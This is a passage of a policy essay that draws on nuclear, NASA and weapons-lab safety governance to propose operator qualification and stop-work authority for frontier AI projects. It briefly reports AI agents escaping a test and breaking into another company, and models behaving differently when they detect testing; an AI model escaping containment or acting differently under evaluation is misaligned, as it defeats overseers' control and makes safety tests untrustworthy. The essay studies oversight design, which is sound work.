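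Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water, but the operators cut them back. Their gauge showed the water rising in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the loop under pressure, and they had learned never to let it fill completely. The level was rising because steam forming elsewhere in the loop was pushing water into the tank. More than a hundred alarms sounded during the early stages. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped.

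The men on shift had begun their careers in the nuclear Navy, but their naval training had not prepared them for how a different plant would behave. There had also been a warning in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same manufacturer, and its operators also cut back the pumps. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote a memorandum urging new instructions for operators, but none reached Three Mile Island in time.

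The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported in October 1979, concluded that inadequate training had contributed significantly to the seriousness of the accident. The operators' training had put too little emphasis on the principles of reactor safety. This shallow training still met the standard of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the plant's candidates had scored above the national average on the NRC's licensing examinations.

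The operators had studied and passed examinations to earn their licenses, and by every official measure they were better than most. A qualification system is limited by how well its examiners understand what can go wrong.

### What Rickover told Congress

Yang writes that Rickover spent most of his testimony on the operators' lack of training and poor culture of responsibility. Rickover was more guarded in his written statement, where he declined to judge the accident because the facts were incomplete, there might be lawsuits, and civilian plants differed from his. He described his own program at length and said that the facts already released seemed to reinforce its principles.

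Rickover also warned the subcommittee against borrowing selectively, saying "you cannot separate out and use the pieces which you like". An admiral whose conventionally powered ships kept breaking down had once asked him for a copy of one procedure, hoping it would solve the problem, but it did not.

Rickover was especially firm that students should train on a real reactor, under the conditions they would meet at sea, and not on a simulator. When a student makes a mistake on a simulator, the instructor moves a switch back and carries on, so the student learns that mistakes have no consequences.

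NRC chairman Hendrie (1979) thanked Rickover for the statement and singled out the section on operator training as "most interesting and helpful". Atomic Insights' *Admiral Rickover’s Final Testimony to Congress* reports that when a senator later asked Rickover whether civilian reactors could be operated safely, he answered "Absolutely, sir."

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

According to an account published by the National Academies, utilities soon realized that the accident raised questions about how the industry selected, trained and evaluated its operators, and they formed a committee to address them. One of the leaders was William Lee, the president of Duke Power. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI Insight* (1999) quotes him as saying that utilities had learned that following the regulations did not necessarily make a plant safe, and that "we're all held hostage by the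 performance of the weakest among us".

The result was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities fund. It began work in Atlanta at the end of 1979. Its first president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of *Nautilus*. Three decades later, its chief executive was another retired admiral, James Ellis (SmartBrief, *Live from #NEA2011*, 2011). *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (2011), a presentation by Wallace, a former utility executive, lists INPO's four main programs as evaluations, training, analysis and assistance.

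An INPO evaluation team, which includes experienced staff from other utilities, spends about two weeks at a plant watching shifts at work. The team reports to the company's chief executive and grades the plant, with 1 as the best grade. INPO does not publish the grades. Its analysis program collects reports of faults from every plant and sends out the lessons. A program like this might have carried the 1977 warning from Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island.

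INPO also accredits each plant's training courses. In the mid-1980s the NRC chose to rely on this accreditation instead of writing detailed rules. A federal appeals court decided in 1990 that Congress had required binding regulations. The NRC issued a training rule in 1993, but a utility can still satisfy it with an accredited program.

INPO cannot fine a company or shut a plant, so it relies on other kinds of pressure. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO's early years, the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how INPO's president showed each plant's grade to the chief executives at a private annual meeting. The head of a badly run plant had to sit among people who knew how it was run and whose own companies it endangered. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) likewise credits the involvement of top executives and harsh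 but private reviews, and discounts federal authority, penalties and public embarrassment.

Reactor owners also face financial pressure. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, all the other reactor owners must help pay. Devanney, a nuclear power blogger and critic of the NRC, argues that this made the plants one another's insurers and that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. The industry's mutual insurer has used INPO's grades in setting premiums.

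The utilities departed from Rickover's approach by using simulators. After the accident, the industry adopted full replicas of plant control rooms, and operators now practice emergencies on them regularly. The industry had little choice, because operators cannot rehearse a core meltdown on a reactor that supplies a city with electricity. The utilities also did without a single responsible head or a prototype for each design, in effect ignoring Rickover's warning against adopting only the parts of his system they liked.

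### Did it work?

The most common measure is the capacity factor, the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it could produce at full power all year. Claims Journal reports that American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time a year after the accident and more than 90 percent in the three years before 2010. Industry figures show that unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to well under one by 2000.

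The timing of the industry's improvement fits INPO's influence only loosely. The average capacity factor was 56 percent in 1980, 58 percent in 1985 and 66 percent in 1990, according to the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office. The biggest gains came in the 1990s, and the average reached 88 percent by 2000. Training may take years to show results, but other things also changed in that decade. Some of the worst plants closed, which raised the average. Starting in the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and companies that specialized in nuclear power bought up reactors. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that competition and consolidation were associated with a 10 percent increase in operating efficiency, mostly from fewer and shorter outages.

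Others credit the government. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* argues that the NRC's reforms between 1979 and 1985 helped turn nuclear power into a relatively safe business. Jeff Place, speaking for INPO in the American Nuclear Society interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), said that the utilities' own teams "deserve the bulk of the credit".

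Capacity factors measure output and only indirectly safety. The accident record measures safety more directly, but it contains only one event. Wallace puts the industry's experience before Three Mile Island at 400 reactor-years without a major accident. By the same arithmetic that applies to the Navy's record, this ruled out only rates above about one accident per 130 reactor-years. The record was therefore consistent with a major accident about every two years among the roughly 70 reactors then operating.

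American civilian plants ran for about 400 reactor-years before Three Mile Island and have run for about 4,500 since without another core meltdown. If the risk had never changed, the chance that a single accident in those 4,900 reactor-years would fall in the first 400 would be 400/4,900, or about 8 percent. The plants therefore probably became safer, but one accident is weak evidence, and it cannot show whether INPO, the NRC, better equipment or experience was responsible.

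### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

Rees studied the company that ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had privately criticized the plant's management for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO then pressed the company's directors to act, and the company's top executives left the following year. Rees concludes that INPO's persuasion worked partly because everyone knew that the NRC could force companies to comply. This weakens the claim that federal authority had little to do with INPO's success.

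Davis-Besse was a worse failure because neither body acted in time. In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the pressure vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and corroded more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a third of an inch thick, which was not designed to hold the pressure, still kept the water in.

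The corrosion had gone on for years. Workers had seen rust-colored deposits on the lid, and air filters in the building had clogged with rust far more often than normal. The company had put off cleaning and inspecting the lid properly because both would have lengthened its shutdowns. In late 2001 the NRC wanted the plant to close for inspection by the end of the year, but later accepted a date in February. The plant did not restart until 2004.

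Davis-Besse had accredited training, licensed operators and regular visits from INPO's evaluators. These did not prevent the hole in its reactor vessel head, because managers had evidence of the problem and kept the plant running. Operator qualification does little about a problem that managers have decided to tolerate.

INPO also depends on everyone joining. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several companies developing new kinds of reactors are reluctant to do so. TerraPower was the first developer of such reactors to join, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*.

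### The operators of an AI project

A state-run frontier AI project would have at least three groups of people whose direct actions could cause serious harm. One group launches and monitors training runs, and decides whether to pause a run when something looks wrong. Another controls which files, passwords, networks and computers can be reached by agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools and little human input. The third group, evaluators, tests new models for dangerous abilities, which can mean encouraging a model to attack a computer system that the evaluators believe they have sealed off.

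INPO's method alone would not suit a state-run frontier AI project. INPO's grades matter because rival companies share the consequences, and a single government project has no peers. The project could instead use naval examiners who report to headquarters. If several contractors trained models for the government, though, their staff could inspect one another's sites, and the government could make them share the cost of an accident, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactor operators.

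Existing schemes for AI staff cover other jobs. In 2025 ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff, introduced credentials for people who audit AI systems and people who manage their security. Since February of that year, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to ensure that employees who work with AI understand it well enough, but it does not require an examination. *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, published in War on the Rocks, proposes training sailors to operate AI weapons much as the Navy trains reactor operators.

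The table below illustrates how naval qualification might translate to an AI project. The AI column is invented, and its numbers are guesses meant to show the scale of the effort.

| Stage | Navy | AI project (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Interviews with senior engineers and the director | Interviews with technical staff, including a case where the candidate must argue for stopping a run |
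| School | Six months of reactor theory and engineering | Eight weeks on how training works, access controls, the ways tests can mislead, and past incidents |
| Supervised practice | 26 weeks on a working reactor | Twelve weeks on small training runs and on agents in a closed network |
| Final test | A watch that all three examiners must pass | The same, with one examiner from government headquarters |
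| Renewal | Drills and examinations of whole crews | Monthly drills, and a new test for each new family of models |

Several of the Navy's methods would carry over with little change. A student at a prototype reactor follows every pipe by hand and draws the system from memory. Someone who controls agents' access could likewise trace and draw every route from the agents' computers to the internet, including those engineers left open for maintenance. Practicing on small training runs would also answer part of Rickover's objection to simulators, since mistakes would waste real money and computing time.

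Drills could start from past incidents, such as the one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Instructors could also base a drill on the valve at Three Mile Island. They would set up a control panel showing that the system had sent a command to cut off an agent's access, while leaving the access open. Operators would pass only if they checked whether the agent could still connect instead of trusting the panel.

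The staffing looks manageable. Keeping three posts staffed day and night takes 504 hours a week, or about 13 people working 40 hours each. Allowing for leave and continuing training, the project might need 18. At 20 weeks each, their initial training would take about seven person-years, which is small next to the staff of a large AI company. Finding and keeping these people may be harder. In a 1979 article that Yang reprinted in *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors*, Rickover held that a person must feel that he owns a job and will stay in it indefinitely, but AI engineers can usually earn more elsewhere.

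### Is there enough to examine?

The objection that nobody has a settled theory of AI applies to examinations, because examiners need to know which answers are wrong. Three Mile Island suggests that examining people on the wrong things can be worse than not examining them, since the operators there uncovered the core by following a rule they had learned about the pressurizer.

This objection is sound for only part of the job. Examiners could not say with much confidence how a person should interpret an odd change in a model's behavior halfway through training, but they could test whether that person knows which accounts an agent can use, how to cut its network connection, whom to call at night and when to stop a run without asking permission. Computer security staff have studied much of this for decades. A sensible scheme would examine people strictly on these subjects and leave the interpretation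 of model behavior to discussion and experience. It would also have to ensure that a certificate in these subjects was not taken as proof that someone could interpret model behavior.

The knowledge would also go out of date quickly. Naval students can learn on one type of plant and serve on a similar one for years, whereas AI companies may replace their best model within months. A student could finish a 20-week course qualified on a system that the project had already retired. The basics of access control and emergency shutdown change more slowly, so the long course could cover those. Short monthly sessions could cover new models and recent incidents, much as INPO sends every plant the lessons from faults elsewhere. The project would still have to retest its examiners often, and the people who know the newest models best would probably be the busiest.

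AI poses a deeper difficulty because AI systems increasingly do the operating. Companies already use models to write code, run experiments and monitor other models for signs of trouble. A person supervising hundreds of agents cannot follow each one, and might face something like the hundred alarms at Three Mile Island, with less time to sort them out. Delayed neutrons give a reactor operator about a minute to respond, and AI systems have no reliable equivalent.

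A project could also qualify the AI systems by testing each one before letting it supervise others. But researchers have found that some models behave differently when their instructions contain signs that they are being tested. Good behavior in a test where nothing is at stake may therefore be poor evidence of how a system will behave on a real network, which is similar to Rickover's complaint about simulators. He had people tested on real reactors instead, but testing on the real system is much riskier with an AI that might escape.

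Qualified people would still be useful, mostly before a run starts. They would check what the agents could access, confirm that the automatic cutoffs worked, and decide whether the run was safe to begin. At Davis-Besse the staff had evidence of the damage, but their managers kept the plant running. An operator who found a fault an hour before an expensive AI run would need the authority to refuse to start it.

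## Personal accountability and the power to stop: NASA after the loss of Columbia

After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that the shuttle program did not work this way. NASA then tried to set up a separate technical authority, modeled partly on Naval Reactors. The shuttle is a fair test of the idea because it was still an experimental vehicle, although NASA flew it to a public schedule.

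### The foam strike

Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the front edge of the left wing. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing during the return to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

Foam had been striking shuttles for 22 years, and managers treated it as a maintenance issue. Three months before Columbia's launch, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster rocket on another flight. The review before the next launch repeated earlier assessments and cleared the shuttle to fly. Nobody mentioned the strike at Columbia's review. While Columbia was in orbit, the manager who chaired the mission team looked up the reasoning behind that clearance and called it "lousy" in an email.

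Engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers turned them down. The engineers then had to show that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. They estimated the damage with a computer model, but the foam that hit the wing was 400 times larger than the debris the model was meant for. The safety staff in the meetings said little.

The Board traced this partly to the way NASA had divided power. The shuttle program controlled cost, schedule, technical requirements and waivers, which are permissions to fly with a part that does not meet a requirement. It had granted 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and more than a third of these had not been reviewed in ten years. The program also paid most of the safety staff who were supposed to check it.

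Investigators had objected to this before. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission asked for a safety office with direct authority across NASA. The agency created the office, but safety staff at its field centers still depended on the programs for money. Congress's auditors criticized this arrangement in 1990, but NASA kept it.

### What NASA saw at Naval Reactors

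NASA had begun studying the Navy before the accident. Its administrator, Sean O'Keefe, wrote to the Navy Secretary in July 2002, and a joint team formed the next month, according to SpaceNews. The team started with SUBSAFE, the Navy's program to keep submarines from flooding, created after *Thresher* sank, and met Naval Reactors in October. NASA (2003) lists a second meeting on January 30, two days before Columbia was lost. Work then stopped until mid-April.

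In May, 15 senior NASA managers joined the team for a three-hour Naval Reactors class on the Challenger accident. The Knolls laboratory was giving the class for the 143rd time, and more than 5,000 people in the naval program had taken it. NASA had no recurring course on safety decisions for its project managers.

The visitors also learned how the office settles disagreements. About 25 section heads reported directly to the director, and their responsibilities overlapped on purpose. A pump problem, for instance, would involve the section for that component, the section for fluid systems and the ship's project officer. They had to agree or put their disagreement on record, and the director settled any disputes they could not resolve. If nobody disagreed, managers had to challenge the proposal themselves. The main contractors earned a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they had less reason to hurry.

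Naval Reactors also wrote requirements that its engineers could meet, and it rarely allowed exceptions. NASA's requirements were more like goals. It knew that some designs would miss them and relied on waivers when they did. Waivers were therefore routine at NASA, which made a dangerous one harder to notice.

In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Board compared NASA with the two naval programs and with the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks Air Force rockets before launch. The Board credited the corporation's checks with helping to hold the failure rate of those rockets to 2.9 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial rockets. The Air Force and commercial launches used different rockets and served different customers, so the checks may explain only part of the gap. The Board wrote that both naval programs kept technical and funding authority separate from program management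 in safety matters.

Naval Reactors fits that description less well than it seems to. Six weeks earlier, the NASA team had found that Naval Reactors was organized more like the shuttle program than like SUBSAFE. Under SUBSAFE, a program manager needs the agreement of a chief engineer who works outside his chain of command. In Naval Reactors, the technical sections and the project officers report to one director, who is also responsible for purchasing and budgets. The director can overrule the technical sections, although project officers cannot.

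The Navy offered NASA two ways to protect engineering judgment. NASA could give technical and financial power to one expert and keep that person in the job long enough to live with the results, or it could divide the power between two people. The Board cited Naval Reactors but recommended dividing the power. Admiral Frank Bowman, then the director of Naval Reactors, told a House committee in October 2003 that he was not qualified to suggest changes for NASA, according to the text published by SpaceRef.

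### How the new authority was to work

The Board's recommendation, numbered R7.5-1, called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority "responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them". It would have these powers:

- It would write and maintain the technical standards for the whole shuttle program, and nobody else could grant a waiver.
- It would decide what counted as an anomaly, meaning an event that engineers must explain.
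- It would run the systems for reporting hazards and analyzing how parts could fail.
- It would check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch.

NASA headquarters would pay the engineers directly, and they would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A companion recommendation, R7.5-2, called for the headquarters safety office to have its own budget and direct control of the shuttle's safety staff.

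If the authority had existed before Columbia's flight, it would have decided, instead of the program, whether the foam strike three months earlier was an anomaly. If the tank did not meet the authority's standards, the program manager would have had to ask for a waiver before launching again. The engineers who judged the request could have tested it by firing foam at a wing panel, as the Board did after the accident, and the program manager could not have cut their pay or moved them to other work. Stephen Turcotte, a Board member, said in an article by Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The program manager would still have decided how to fix the tank, what to spend and how long to wait.

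The NASA team that studied the Navy had already warned that every person with an independent veto takes some authority, and some accountability, away from the project manager. Responsibility then moves up to the level where the separate chains of command meet, which for the shuttle was the NASA administrator.

### Warrants and their replacement

NASA set up the authority in early 2005 and put its chief engineer in charge. He issued warrants, or written grants of authority, to senior engineers. Some covered a whole vehicle, such as the shuttle, and others a field, such as structures or materials. The idea came from the Navy, which had a similar system for its ships. By then, NASA had also founded an Engineering and Safety Center to do independent tests and analysis, according to its plan for returning to flight.

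The first reviews were mixed. The shuttle flew again in July 2005, and a large piece of foam came off the tank and missed the wing. Kestenbaum (2005) reported that an outside task group thought NASA had completed 12 of 15 safety improvements. Richard Covey, the group's co-chair, thought managers were accepting risk appropriately. Seven of the group's 26 members disagreed strongly enough to write an annex to the final report. *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management* (Harwood, 2005) reports that they blamed poor leadership for declining engineering rigor and for cultural problems that had persisted after the accident.

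NASA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, complained that some of the documents NASA offered as proof of change were only plans to make changes (NASA OIG, *NASA's Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges*). In August 2005 the inspector general also published *Risks Associated with NASA's Plan for Technical Authority*. At a NASA conference that year, a technical assistant in the space station program said that the reforms had not reached people below management and that there was "no buy-in at the grassroots level", according to SpaceNews.

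In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modeled NASA's safety culture and analyzed the risks of the new authority. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, treats an organization as a control system, in which people set limits, act on them and report back. Her group examined how each duty in NASA's plan could fail. The person responsible might not do it, do it badly, do it too late or stop too soon. In a longer report to NASA, the group listed about 250 risks of this kind.

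The group then simulated the authority's future many times with different assumptions. In some runs it stayed respected and kept risk down for years, although complacency slowly weakened it. In others it lost credibility early. Good engineers then avoided its posts, its analysis got worse, and managers found it easier to overrule, which further reduced its credibility. The number of waivers rose only after risk had risen, while a growing backlog of incidents under investigation gave earlier warning. The simulations show how an authority could lose its influence while keeping its legal powers, but they cannot predict how likely either future was, because the modelers had to estimate how strongly each factor affected the others.

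The warrants lasted little more than a year. Michael Griffin, who became administrator in April 2005, thought the field centers should be responsible for the quality of their engineering. NASA replaced the warrants in 2006. Under the new arrangement, described in its 2007 project rules, technical authority passed from the administrator to the chief engineer, then to the directors of the centers and their engineering departments. NASA still paid these engineers from outside the program's budget, as the Board had wanted. But the program manager formally accepted risks, with the technical authority's agreement, and disputes went up both chains of command until someone settled them.

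The review before the July 2006 launch soon put this arrangement to a serious test. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded their opposition to flying because they thought foam over some brackets on the tank could still break off. Griffin overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could wait at the space station for rescue if the shuttle was damaged, and that a delay would leave less time for the remaining flights before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. The shuttle landed safely.

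The dissent at this review was in the open, an improvement on 2003. The two officials put their objections in writing, and a named person overruled them and gave his reasons. This is close to how Naval Reactors settles disagreements. Under the Board's design, however, the final decision on any waiver would have belonged to the engineers, not to Griffin, who was also responsible for finishing the space station on time.

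The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing a crew, but that is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. At that rate, the chance of completing 22 flights safely would have been (111/113)^22, or about 68 percent, without any improvement.

### What NASA could not copy

A president can replace the NASA administrator at any time. O'Keefe served about three years and left just as the new authority was starting, and Griffin, who reorganized it, served less than four. A Naval Reactors director with an eight-year term will probably still be in office when a bad decision causes trouble. The NASA team found that engineers lower down in Naval Reactors also expected to be responsible for a recommendation for the rest of their careers.

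NASA also lacked a single line of responsibility. Naval Reactors depended on three main contractors and 30 to 35 critical suppliers, while the shuttle's engineers worked for many contractors and at several NASA centers, each with its own director. In 1996 NASA had handed much of the shuttle's operation to one company, and many of the experienced government engineers who could have checked its work moved to other jobs. Without such engineers to tell when a contractor's analysis is wrong, an authority over technical standards is of little use.

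Some differences between Naval Reactors and NASA came from their machines. Naval reactors tend to fail slowly, while a shuttle failure could kill the crew in moments. By 2003 the Navy had more than 5,400 reactor-years of experience, while the shuttles had spent about three years in orbit. NASA also could not start over with achievable requirements, because the shuttles were already built and thousands of their critical parts flew on waivers.

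At Naval Reactors, the engineer who wrote a proposal remained responsible for its safety, even though one section reviewed reactor safety. The office had no separate safety department of the kind NASA was trying to strengthen, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did assess each new reactor design. NASA could add an independent checker fairly quickly, but it would have needed years to develop engineers who did not rely on one.

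### Who can stop work at an AI company

The three leading American AI companies have published frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train further or release. The table shows who decides under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, and under Anthropic's policy.

| Company | Who decides | Who can overrule them | Do they also run cost and schedule? |
|---|---|---|---|
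| OpenAI | The chief executive or someone he names, on advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The board, through its Safety and Security Committee | Yes |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together | The board | The chief executive does; the officer has also led research |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, such as one on the safety of highly capable AI | Senior management at DeepMind and Google | The councils include executives who do |

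OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the least power of the bodies in the table. Its members are company leaders appointed by the chief executive, who can reject the safeguards they recommend and accept the remaining risk himself. The board's committee is more independent. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California confirm that it can halt a release. But the committee is part-time and relies mostly on company staff to report problems. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and promised to rewrite its safety rules, so its leaders can stop work when they want to.

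Anthropic comes closest to naming one responsible person. Its Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the safety policy, approves training and release decisions that fall under it, and must tell the board about serious violations. In October 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A chief science officer understands the technology very well, as a Naval Reactors director does. But Kaplan is also responsible for research that the policy might stop, and the Columbia Board wanted to separate those duties. Anthropic's board has some protection from commercial pressure, because a trust whose members own no shares in the company can choose a majority of the directors.

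Google DeepMind's framework names no single officer. Councils of senior staff review the evidence and the safety measures when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, answers to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company. Either could presumably stop a project, but an engineer with a concern would find it harder to tell from the framework who decides.

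None of the three companies has an equivalent of the authority proposed in R7.5-1, whose engineers would own the requirements, grant the only waivers and have no stake in the schedule. The companies also write their own requirements and can change them. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards shortly before it took effect. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate, because it no longer intended to pause alone without a significant lead over competitors. The company published both changes, and there are reasonable arguments for each. But at NASA a program that could not meet a requirement at least had to ask for a waiver, which left the requirement in place for the next flight.

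The frameworks also concentrate on releases, but a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A technical authority for AI would therefore need a say in training, testing and internal use, much as the Board wanted NASA to have its own technical authority to control hazards throughout the shuttle's life.

Money is another weak point. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured. Fortune reported the following May, after the company had broken up the team, that the team never received that share. Safety researchers need computing time to test a model, so a manager who controls the chips can weaken their work without overruling anyone. A government project could give its technical authority a separate budget and reserved computers, and Congress could check whether it received them.

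European rules go part of the way toward the Board's separation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which all three companies signed in 2025, calls for each company to make a senior executive responsible for monitoring its most serious risks. That executive must not also run research or product development. The executive supports and monitors the company's risk work, but the code does not give them the power to stop a training run.

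### One person or several

The history of the foam supports having one accountable person. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that responsibility for foam lost from this part of the tank shifted between the office for the tank and the office for the orbiter, the part of the shuttle that carries the crew. On some flights, nobody classified the loss as an anomaly. Many people knew about the foam, and each could reasonably assume that it was somebody else's job. A single official required to sign a statement that the tank was safe would have had a strong reason to ask for tests.

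The first objection is that AI is too broad a subject for one person to master. The director of Naval Reactors is responsible for one kind of machine. A responsible officer at an AI company may have to judge whether a model could help someone make a virus, break into a power company or deceive its own testers, and whether foreign spies could steal it. Few people know two of these subjects well. But the director doesn't master every part of a reactor either. He has about 300 engineers at headquarters, hears their disagreements before he decides, and knows enough to notice when an argument is weak. An AI officer could probably work this way with a large enough technical staff, but one with a dozen people would mostly be approving other people's conclusions.

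In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) give a different reason to doubt that a single officer would be enough. They argue from earlier disasters that safety depends on how people, incentives and equipment interact, and that no single component provides it. They still recommend high-level posts for safety staff and rewards for habitual critics, whom they call "curmudgeons". But an officer can do little if the people below have learned not to bring bad news, and NASA's experience in 2003 supports them on this point.

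A single holder of the power to stop is also easier to pressure. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. It had the legal right to do so, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A single officer who is an employee, and perhaps owns a lot of the company's shares, would be in a weaker position than the board was.

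A long fixed term helps an official resist pressure but makes a bad one harder to remove. Rickover's career illustrates the risk. In 1985 the Navy censured him for accepting about $67,000 in gifts over many years from General Dynamics, which built submarines for his program. He denied that the gifts had affected his decisions, and he had fought the company bitterly over its costs. But few people could have checked his denial, because he had run the office for more than thirty years.

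Naval Reactors avoids part of this problem by making its director accountable for going ahead while letting several other people stop the work without asking him. The director personally authorizes the first start of each new reactor. During the tests, a joint group from the shipyard, the laboratory, the ship's crew and the local Naval Reactors office must approve the work unanimously, and the people monitoring a test can stop it whenever the plant looks unsafe.

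This rule would suit AI training fairly well, because engineers save copies of a model during training and can usually resume from the last one. Suppose a training run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. A pause then costs $200,000 an hour, or $4.8 million a day. A project could afford to let an operator stop a run overnight and explain why in the morning. A pause of several weeks would cost far more and could let a competitor catch up, so the head of the project would have to make that decision.

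Giving more people the power to stop also produces more false alarms. Five people might each have an even chance of noticing a real fault and a 2 percent chance of stopping a sound run by mistake. If they judge independently, at least one will catch the fault about 97 percent of the time, but they will also stop about 10 percent of sound runs. These numbers are invented, but any such group faces the same trade-off. People who trained together and work for the same manager don't judge independently, and at NASA many had learned to see foam as harmless. A government project would do better if some of the five worked for a different employer and were paid from a different budget.

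## Naval discipline in research laboratories: the US nuclear weapons complex

Work at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons is closer to frontier AI research than a shuttle flight is, because scientists there often run an experiment precisely because nobody knows how it will turn out, while a shuttle flight follows a plan even when the vehicle is experimental. Two retired admirals tried to make these laboratories work more like the Navy, James Watkins as Secretary of Energy from 1989 to 1993 and Peter Nanos as director of the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico in 2004.

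The laboratories could also do the AI work themselves. In *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, recommends them as a base for government AI work. He notes that 14,000 federal officials supervise the Energy Department's 95,000 contractor staff "at least theoretically".

### Watkins and the weapons plants

For decades, private companies ran the plants that made plutonium and tritium for warheads, and the Department of Energy largely left them alone. In 1987 a National Research Council committee called this a "loose-knit system of largely self-regulated contractors", according to Gosling and Fehner's history of the department's environmental cleanup. In August 1988 a reactor at Savannah River in South Carolina surged in power unexpectedly while operators tried to restart it. By Watkins's confirmation hearing the following February,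 safety problems had closed the three main weapons plants, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported.

Watkins was a submariner from Rickover's program who had gone on to lead the Navy. He later recalled that whenever he asked who was responsible, "each person pointed to the one at his left". In May 1989 he moved responsibility for safety at Savannah River from the department's separate safety office to Defense Programs, the division that produced the weapons, much as Naval Reactors leaves safety to its engineers. Members of Congress protested that he was removing a check that worked. Their objection was reasonable, because Watkins himself blamed Defense Programs for 35 years of putting production first.

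In June 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made plutonium parts, looking for evidence of environmental crimes. Three weeks later Watkins announced a ten-point plan. At least 51 percent of a contractor's bonus would depend on its safety, health and environmental record, compared with about 20 percent at Rocky Flats before. A contractor with a poor record could lose the entire bonus. A safety bonus gives a company a reason to prevent accidents but also not to report them. Naval Reactors avoided this problem by paying fixed fees.

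The plan also created the Tiger Teams, groups of specialists who inspected each site for violations. The first spent three weeks at a nuclear waste site in West Valley, New York, and reported 122 findings. By November 1992 the teams had assessed 35 sites.

In July 1990 the department issued an order on the "conduct of operations", with 18 chapters of rules much like those on a nuclear submarine. The rules covered handing over a shift, keeping a log, locking equipment off before working on it, and having a second person check that a valve was in the right position.

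### What the inspectors found

The Department of Energy's *Tiger Team Assessments Seventeen through Thirty-Five* (1992) summarizes the last 19 inspections, including the one at Los Alamos. More than three years after Watkins took office, it concluded that the sites "had not fully committed" to putting safety and the environment ahead of their programs. About half did not meet the department's objectives for checking their own work. Almost two-thirds had no formal process for tracing the causes of problems and learning from them.

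The most common fault was a missing or inadequate written program. The department warned against comparing sites by their number of findings, because a site with no program might receive one finding while a site with a new program missing three parts might receive three. The inspections are therefore better evidence of paperwork than of how people behaved when no inspector was present.

*When Tiger Teams prowled*, an account by Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, describes how the laboratory was inspected. Researchers complained that the inspections were disruptive and took too much money from science, but Watkins did not give way. Tom Row, who led the preparations, first sent his own auditors through the buildings. In one of the laboratories they found many instruments that nobody had calibrated as required. The researchers there resisted until senior managers intervened, and their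 laboratory then passed. Nearly thirty years later, Row said the inspections had "changed the culture."

Row was describing his own work, so his verdict is probably generous. But the uncalibrated instruments are a good example of a problem where discipline also served research, since bad measurements spoil experiments as well as endanger people.

The production plants offer no comparable evidence, because nobody found out whether they could run safely at full production after the reforms. Watkins told the Secretary of Defense in 1989 that the Savannah River reactors would restart in 1990. One ran briefly in 1992 but never resumed production, and Rocky Flats never made plutonium parts again. The end of the Cold War had removed much of the need for what they made.

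### Los Alamos stops work

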